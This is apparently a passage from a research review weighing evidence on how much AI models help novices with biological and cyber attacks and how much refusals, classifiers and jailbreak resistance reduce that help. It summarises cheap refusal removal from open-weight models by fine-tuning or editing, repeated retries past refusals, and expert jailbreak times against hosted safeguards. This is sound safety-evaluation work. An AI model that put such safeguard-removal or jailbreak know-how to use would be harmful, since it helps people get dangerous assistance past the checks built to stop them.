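Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests, because it comes from automated coding of participants' written notes. The prompts for those notes didn't ask about refusals, so the figure counts people who didn't bring the subject up. The coding also can't be very reliable, since it found "LLM refusal" in the notes of 24.7% of participants with models and 22.1% of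 participants *without* them.

The questions also came from benchmarks and stated no harmful purpose, so a well-designed filter might have had no reason to block most of them. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models by themselves on the long virology task, two refused most or all of it. But participants could choose among several models, so anyone refused by one could ask another. The study shows at most that safeguards rarely got in the way of novices who asked technical questions and had a choice of models. It didn't test how often the same models would have helped with an openly harmful request.

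### A graded plan is not an executed attack

Amazon's trial found no material uplift in biology, while Zhang and colleagues found substantial uplift. The two studies tested different models and measured different outcomes. Answering a hard question correctly is only one step in a plan, and an attacker would still have to carry out the plan.

Nobody carried out the plans in the RAND or Amazon trials, so the experts had to predict the results using simplifying assumptions. Amazon asked its experts to score each stage of a plan as if every earlier stage had worked. This makes the scores for separate stages comparable, but a plan can score well at each stage and still be likely to fail overall. If an attack has five stages, and each has a 50% chance of success once the previous one has worked, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. Partly for this reason, Amazon also collected separate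 ratings for whole plans.

Past attempts show how much can go wrong after the planning. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues cite a database of 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent. An agent was used in 214 of them, and 11 resulted in 100 or more casualties. Mouton and colleagues also expected carrying out a biological attack to be harder than planning one. A model that improves the plan may not prevent a failed purchase, a laboratory mistake or a neighbour becoming suspicious.

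A trial like this can also understate how much a model would help an attacker. Amazon's participants had six hours to write a first plan, while a real attacker might have months and could go back to the model every time something failed. Help with fixing mistakes may be the most valuable thing a model offers, and a trial that ends when the plan is handed in doesn't measure it. So a rise in plan scores shouldn't be counted as a rise in the probability of harm, and finding no rise doesn't prove that the model wouldn't help later.

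Blinding is also imperfect. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with models were longer and contained more step-by-step lists, so graders who see enough plans may be able to guess which ones were written with a model.

### Trials in computer security

Computer attacks are easier to test in full, because people can carry them out on an isolated network and researchers can check what they broke into. Even so, researchers have run few controlled trials of AI help in security.

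RAND's trial for the UK's AI Security Institute is the closest to the misuse question. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, which randomised 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026 and was designed to measure what AI adds for lower-skilled attackers. A later report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), says that participants generally struggled even with AI, the uplift was not statistically significant, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

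A smaller trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect. The researchers recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack on a network to find its weaknesses. They paired participants by experience and randomly chose one in each pair to use a model inside a coding agent. After eight hours, the average score was 65.95 with AI and 26.75 without. Everyone got into the outer part of the network, but 65% of those with AI reached the internal part, compared with 15% of those without. The AI user did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest scorer worked without AI.

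Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it rarely interrupted on safety grounds. Refusals therefore had little effect on the result, which mostly measures capability and scaffolding together. It is a reasonable estimate of what an experienced person gains from a cooperative agent, but it does not measure what refusals would have prevented.

The difference from RAND's 157-person trial could come from the participants' skill, the newer model, the agent or the lack of refusals. No published trial varies these factors one at a time. Until one does, I would not average the two results, because the two studies tested different things.

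 Averaging them would give a number that describes nobody.

Evidence on whether novices or experts gain more from AI help is mixed. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two challenges in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. Each person had AI help on one challenge, chosen at random. Novices' comprehension rose by about 98%, to the level of the experts, while the experts gained little. But in competition results from the training company Hack The Box, experienced teams gained from AI agents and less-skilled teams did worse, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI with 958 that didn't, but it didn't assign them at random, so the teams may have differed in other ways. Basque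 and colleagues' result deserves more weight, though only for the narrow task of understanding code.

Other recent work is useful for seeing how people use these tools, but not for measuring uplift. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) draws on logs and surveys from a live hacking contest. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) followed a single student with no hacking experience.

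The null result from RAND's trial may already be out of date. By June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues had concluded that AI agents available in April made offensive capabilities much more widely accessible than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. They compared agents with humans and didn't measure how much people improved when given agents, so this isn't an uplift estimate. But it suggests that a novice's own skill now limits the outcome less than it did when the trial's 157 participants used chatbots.

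## Testing what models add in a laboratory

Trials that use written plans and test questions leave out the physical work. A novice with correct written instructions can still contaminate the samples or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down. If tacit knowledge matters a great deal, a chatbot that gives excellent answers may add little to what a novice can make.

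Models do help with written work, as Zhang and colleagues found. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Researchers have to test novices in a laboratory to find out whether that help carries over to practical work.

### The 153-person trial

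*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest such trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using models.

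Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. All the materials were low-risk. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed three core tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

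Four of the people with models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The table combines the paper's confidence intervals with success rates from Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
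| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and people with models also succeeded about six days sooner on that task. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, at 80% with models and 63% without. This result deserves only modest weight because leaving out people who stopped coming can unbalance groups that started out equal, and because the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

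Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead. The researchers' analysis of progress through the steps put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

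### What the result says about filters

The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers can't explain the small effect. Refusal training could, but the paper doesn't mention it. In a companion forecasting study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues write that "some relevant models" had their biosecurity safeguards removed, which suggests that others kept theirs.

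Refusals probably made little difference because, as in Zhang and colleagues' trial, the requests looked harmless and participants could switch models. Active Site's researchers read the transcripts, and the problem they described was wrong advice. In the three-part product, willingness was probably close to 1, yet the uplift was still small. The remaining possible explanations are the models' knowledge, the participants' skill at getting it out of them, and the participants' skill at lab work.

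A classifier can't prevent more uplift than the unfiltered model provides. The trial's best estimate is that mid-2025 chatbots gave novices little uplift in this work, and the top of the confidence interval was about seven more successes per hundred novices. The trial doesn't set such a limit for skilled people or for help with planning.

The 5% and 7% success rates also don't show how many novices could build a dangerous virus. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately. But it also made the work harder than in real life by not letting participants ask a human for help or study outside the sessions. Both groups worked under the same conditions, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either rate alone.

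### Two other sources of laboratory evidence

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it.

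With groups this small, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. The paper reports total successes after a second attempt as four of five with the model and three of five without. The second figure appears to be an error, because the group without the model had one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to hide any advantage from the model.

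The pilot is more useful for its observations of how people and models worked together. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that took video and audio repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model largely avoided this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

AISI is more positive about laboratory help. It reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no sample sizes, success rates or results for a comparison group, so readers cannot calculate the uplift. Novices without AI also succeeded at hard tasks in Active Site's trial. Heavier users in AISI's studies may have succeeded more often because they were more determined and so asked more questions, and Active Site found no clear link between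 use and success at growing cells.

### Was it a null result or a weak test?

Active Site chose its sample size assuming a much larger effect, with 18.8% of people finishing the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

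The trial is still informative. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of participants would succeed without models and 27% with them. Four of the 77 participants with models succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%, so the trial is strong evidence against the 27% prediction. The virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% without models and 40% with them.

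The results by task make it less clear that the low success rates in both groups reflect a practical barrier that better answers won't remove. Growing cells depends heavily on careful handling and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and models seemed to help most with this task. Models did worst on assembling DNA, part of which is done entirely on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied that task by reading the AI group's transcripts and notebooks. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 27 used the wrong components in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The trial had counted 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly, which made it look as if most people had failed at the bench.

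Wrong choices therefore stopped 31 people before their practical skill could affect the outcome. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the task instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even with a workable plan, 17 of 29 people failed, so practical skill still limited success.

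It is unclear how long that barrier would hold. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people confuse two kinds of know-how. Beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They point out that thousands of students learn laboratory skills every year. However, those students generally have teachers, and the novices in Active Site's trial had none. In eight weeks, most of the novices managed to grow cells, but very few completed the whole sequence. The argument is convincing for single techniques but much less so for a long series of them.

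Participants' skill with the models also limited how much the models helped. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. METR (2026), an AI evaluation nonprofit, warns that such inexperience may lead trials to underestimate real-world help. Its researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial.

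### Newer models and the missing repeat

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with poorly written questions. This is good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, at least on tasks where bad advice was the main obstacle. But no novices used the newer models in a laboratory, so these findings don't measure uplift. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) uses 100 tasks to test how well AI agents interpret raw experimental data, but it doesn't measure uplift either.

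Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial. Active Site has committed to running more, and METR recommends one about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and occupied a four-person team for over a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was under way. METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. It also thinks a delay between release and trial may be tolerable for hosted models, whose safeguards a company can still tighten, but not for irreversible releases.

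After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. The forecasters may have overcorrected, and Parry and colleagues note that models' test scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

The forecasters also estimated how a larger effect would change the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. If a repeat of the experiment found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold difference in the laboratory therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk. These are only judgements, but they show why an uplift ratio shouldn't be applied directly to an estimate of deaths.

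Automation could eventually make a novice's skill matter less. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and coordinate the equipment that carries them out. The person who requests an experiment there no longer needs to know how to do it by hand. But humans built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and its developers didn't test whether novices could use it for dangerous work.

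## Testing open-weight models with their refusals removed

Researchers can learn little from the trials with human participants about how much harm refusals prevent. Active Site's novices asked questions that looked harmless, and in RAND's trial nobody could separate the effect of the models' refusals from the effect of their limited capability. Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can remove a model's refusals and put the same questions to the original and the altered copy. The difference in how much dangerous help the two give is called the safety gap. If the altered copy gives much more, the refusals were preventing that additional help.

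This comparison needs no participants, so it is practical to repeat for every new model. The size of the gap shows how much help the refusals withhold, but it doesn't show how much more harm a person could do with that help.

### How easily refusals come off

Published work has removed refusals at little cost, either by training a model further or by editing it directly. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article for CTC at West Point by Adam Hadley of the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, cites a 2023 experiment by Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish. For less than $200, they cut the refusal rate of Llama 2-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter model, to about 1%. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and models with more of them are usually more capable.) In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in several open-weight models to a single pattern of internal activity.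 They could suppress this pattern without further training, and the models' other abilities seemed to suffer little.

Developers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove, with limited success. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that outside testers have repeatedly undone protections designed to survive tampering. They write that an attack on even the more durable protections may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, but they are unsure how hard it would be for an attacker to get suitable training data.

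### The gap in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5

In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. They tested Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion. They asked each model 1,111 openly harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automated grader judged whether the model complied.

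The table gives the biology results for the edited copies. The last two columns multiply accuracy by compliance, as earlier. The smallest Qwen and the largest Llama are missing because editing did not work well on them.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Accuracy, edited | Compliance, original | Compliance, edited | Product, edited | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 56% | 2% | 67% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
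| Llama 3 | 66% | 3% | 85% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 8 | 74% | 0% | 98% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 70 | 82% | 18% | 99% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 65% | 75% | 92% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 7 | 74% | 43% | 99% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32 | 81% | 20% | 100% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 72 | 84% | 21% | 98% | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Editing changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points in any of these models, so the original refusals had blocked access to knowledge the models still had. Similarly, further training on harmful examples raised the 405-billion-parameter Llama's compliance rate from 3% to 80%, while its accuracy stayed at 85%.

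Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with model size. This is right as a general trend, but the reasons differ between the two model families. In Llama, the product for the edited models more than doubles from the smallest model to the 70-billion-parameter one. About half of that growth comes from greater knowledge and half from the editing, which removed refusals more completely in larger models. The gap still narrows between 8 and 70 billion parameters, because the original 70-billion-parameter model already answered 18% of the harmful questions.

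Among the Qwen models, the gap between the originals and the altered copies widens with model size, mostly because the larger originals refuse more. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model already complied with three-quarters of the harmful questions, so removing its refusals made little difference. The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.65. About 0.33 of that increase comes from better refusals in the larger originals, and only 0.22 comes from more dangerous altered copies.

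The safety gap alone is a poor measure of danger, because a model that never refuses has a gap of zero however capable it is. The gap is useful for judging refusal training, but a decision about whether to release a model should use the altered copy's score.

People can also remove refusals by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues trained some copies only on harmless answers, to imitate a user adapting a model for ordinary work. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 86% of the biology questions, up from almost none. A company that customises a model could unintentionally publish a largely unguarded copy.

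### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers seldom publish tests like these. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, and only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss included tests of the model after tampering. Other developers may have run tests without reporting them. Hadley writes that he knows of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind, but he overlooks OpenAI's.

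Wallace et al. made one version of gpt-oss that stopped refusing, and others that they also trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cyberattacks. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The refusals were easy to remove. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, and scores on general benchmarks held up.

The effect in biology depended heavily on the test. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fully retrained version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The other in-house biology tests used mostly harmless questions, which the released model rarely refused, so removing refusals could raise those scores much less. Web browsing accounted for much of the remaining improvement. The fully retrained model still did worse than experts at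 finding errors in laboratory procedures.

In computer security, the original model never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Specialised training helped only slightly, and the gain could have been due to chance. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace et al. attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches, which extra security training did little to fix.

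OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from the rivals. Gpt-oss's real advance over them is probably smaller than the tests suggest, which strengthens OpenAI's case that the release added little risk. However, Wallace et al. acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a well-funded attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. All the comparison models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the reassuring result should not be assumed to hold for newer models.

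### Chinese models that rarely refused

Government testers at AISI have since examined stronger open-weight models from China, including Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, reported that the tests were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

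Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 behaved similarly. In a joint assessment, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. They tested it shortly before Moonshot published the weights.

On tasks like these, the safety gap would be close to zero because the original models already comply. Kimi K3 was limited by its capability. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

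These tests also don't show that the models would help with an openly criminal request, since a model might treat a simulated network as legitimate security practice. Hadley's pilot benchmark asked 27 models, most of them open-weight, for help with terrorism. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. Two altered models in the sample, both available from ordinary download sites, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The article doesn't give results for the unaltered versions of those two models, so readers can't calculate their safety gaps from it.

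AISI found that the two open models performed about as well as the best hosted models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. If the lag stays this short, refusals in a hosted model will delay access to a given level of hacking help by only a few months. It may not, because two hosted models made unusually large jumps in April 2026 and AISI did not predict when open models would match them. Price is unlikely to stop anyone from switching to an open model, since a long test run at list prices cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the comparable Claude models.

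### What the tests can miss

Choosing the right answer from four options is easier than giving someone useful help. Guessing also inflates the scores of the weakest models most. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, the smallest Llama, with 56% accuracy, knows about 41% of the answers, and the 70-billion-parameter model, with 82%, knows about 76%. Correcting for guesses would make the estimated danger rise more steeply with model size than it does in the table.

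Removing refusals can also make models much more compliant while barely improving their competence. Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, measured the two separately in small Qwen models. Suppressing refusals raised the share of clearly harmful requests that the models answered from 10% to 47%, but the average score on legitimate security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. The compliance figures are rough because the study used just ten clearly harmful prompts. Still, reporting only the rise in compliance would have overstated how much more useful the models had become.

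Automated graders also introduce errors. In 15% of the responses in Hadley's pilot, the model opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied everything the user had asked for. A grader that looks for apologetic phrases would count those responses as refusals. One that checks only for compliance counts confident nonsense as dangerous help. Dombrowski and colleagues used a grader known to agree well with human judgements of harmfulness, but their compliance score doesn't measure whether an answer would work.

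Removing refusals can also damage a model in ways that hide its capability. When Dombrowski and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmful examples, the quality of its answers to trivia questions fell from 0.93 to 0.70. The edited copy scored 0.92. Multiple-choice accuracy was almost identical in both copies, so that test alone would have missed the damage. An evaluator who tried only the training method might have concluded that removing refusals ruins a model.

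Even a good edited copy differs from the original in more than its refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared original and edited versions of two models on 21,600 predictions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall. Neither original refused the task, so any difference was a side effect of the editing. The edited versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Google's Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. Stated confidence rose in one model and fell in the other, and no version had real forecasting skill. A before-and-after comparison therefore measures more than the effect of removing refusals, though it is hard to say whether the other changes would help or hinder someone planning a crime.

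Fafuła also had to throw out a whole run because one downloaded copy came with an outdated formatting file that garbled the instructions. Anyone testing altered models from the internet could mistake a fault like that for an effect of the alteration.

### Do refusals still put off casual users?

Refusals that cost $200 to remove might still prevent harm, because most people never alter a model. Someone who asks a dangerous question on impulse may give up after a refusal. This is the main argument for refusal training in open-weight models, and it weakens as more people find altered copies. A good altered copy has about as much knowledge as the original, so refusals prevent hardly any uplift for people who switch to one.

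Nobody appears to have measured how many people switch to models with their refusals removed, but there is better evidence on how easy switching would be. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used 8,608 online model repositories to track altered models and tested 20 of them on unsafe requests. More than half of the models came in a format designed for ordinary consumer computers. Some with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as those with 70 billion.

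Altered models are a small share of those available. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, hosts more than 2 million models with 1.7 billion total downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). The repositories in Sokhansanj's study would be less than half a percent of those models. This share is weak evidence of how much people use altered models, because one popular model can have more users than thousands of obscure ones. Download counts also include automatic requests by software, and one downloaded copy can serve many people.

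Downloads also don't show what people want the models for. Many users have lawful reasons, such as writing violent fiction or doing security work that a cautious model refuses. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of these models in cybercrime, describes malicious use as increasing, but identifies finding the models at scale as the biggest barrier to studying them. The clearest evidence of harm comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The need to find a modified version has plainly not stopped large numbers of offenders from using image generators, though text models may differ.

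Hosting sites could make switching harder. Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of providers of altered models accounted for over 60% of downloads, so removing a small share of accounts would make many of the most popular copies harder to get. It would also inconvenience lawful users, and determined users would look elsewhere. Casper and colleagues add that hosting sites already struggle to identify models that break their rules.

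For the largest models, hardware is a more serious obstacle than refusals. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so a lone user who wants privacy has to use a smaller and probably less capable model. Hadley points out that this protection would disappear if someone with enough computing power ran an altered copy as an online service, because customers would need only an account.

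## Estimating how well refusals and filters hold in hosted models

Customers can't edit a hosted model's weights, so anyone who wants harmful help from one has to get past its safeguards with prompts. A way of prompting that does this is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Estimating how much harm the safeguards prevent requires measuring how much refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and bans each contribute, and how long they hold against someone who keeps trying.

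### What classifiers add to refusal training

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published in January 2025, gives an unusually clean comparison of a model with and without classifiers. One classifier screened the model's inputs and another screened its outputs. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In automated tests about chemical weapons, the model alone refused 14% of jailbreak attempts, while the system with classifiers refused more than 95%.

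In the earlier formula, willingness fell from 0.86 to below 0.05. The test contained only jailbreaks, which are designed to defeat refusal training, so the result doesn't show that refusal training is nearly worthless. Many people simply ask for what they want, and refusals can work much better against them, as they did in the original 8-billion-parameter Llama. The 14% figure is suitable for people who use jailbreaks but far too low for people who ask directly.

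The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Both increases apply to the system behind the 95% figure. The paper's other main result came from an earlier prototype that refused many more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The paper therefore doesn't show that a single system both had the low refusal rate and withstood human attackers.

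Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, narrowed that gap by testing four designs with human attackers and measuring the designs' refusals on real traffic. They counted a jailbreak as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Running cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures found | Failures per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
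|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Check on the model's internal activity first, classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

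The newest design saves a lot of compute, and the evidence for this is convincing. It sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the compute-heavy classifier, and its first check reuses calculations the model has already done.

The gain in strength is less certain because testers found so few failures. If the newest design were no better than the oldest, its testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious failures on average, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions, the payments and the guarded model during the series. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

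Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. However, their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. On that comparison, the new design cut refusals by about a third. Most of the drop from 0.38% must have come from something else, such as different thresholds or traffic.

The newest design seems to be strong partly because it combines a check on the model's internal activity with a separate classifier. Their mistakes tend to overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. This lowers the correlation ρ in the formula for layered filters, so fewer harmful requests pass both checks.

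Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Two methods that worked against the older design cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An estimate for someone who gets through should use the reduced capability, but the size of the loss depends on the method, and Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lose less.

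Testing only the finished product can hide a failure in one layer of safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model with all its safeguards, with its biology classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards. On one biosecurity benchmark, the full product refused every time, but an early version without classifiers rarely refused, so the classifiers were responsible for nearly all the refusals. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the benchmark even without classifiers. OpenAI knew by then which benchmark had exposed the problem, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of how the model would respond to other requests.

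None of these comparisons measures how much protection monitoring and bans add, which might be a lot. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newest design in an estimated 1,736 hours, or roughly 114 an hour, to find one serious failure. A provider should easily notice a customer who sends weapons questions at that rate, but it has much less to notice when someone arrives with a jailbreak that already works.

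### How long safeguards hold against experts

The share of attempts blocked is a useful measure of how well refusals and filters stop someone who tries once or twice. A persistent person needs only one universal jailbreak, so the time it takes to find one matters more in their case.

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and it records how long each one takes its experts. For requests about biological misuse, they took 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak another released six months later. This is progress, but the comparison covers only two models. The 10-minute attack was also already public, while AISI had to develop a new attack for the second model.

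Progress has also been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's team, reported that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harms. Across recent models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Giving a single time for "hosted models" would therefore be misleading, and applying a biology result to fraud would be even more misleading.

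Safeguards against cyber misuse have since increased. In spring 2026, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version was effective.

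More capable models won't necessarily be harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's score on a standard science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. AISI attributes most of the differences between models to how much effort companies put into their defences.

Davies calls the time needed to attack a model "a pretty rough metric". Testers improve with practice and reuse attacks from earlier models, so a shorter time may reflect a better tester. A novice would probably need far longer than AISI's experts. AISI also points out that a model's compliance doesn't show that its answers are accurate or that a novice could use them.

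Averages can also mislead, because they often cover only the testers who succeeded. In the work by Cunningham and colleagues, a skilled tester found the one serious failure in the newest design after 30 hours. Dividing all the testing time by the number of failures gives 1,736 hours, which is closer to the effort the whole group needed to produce one success.

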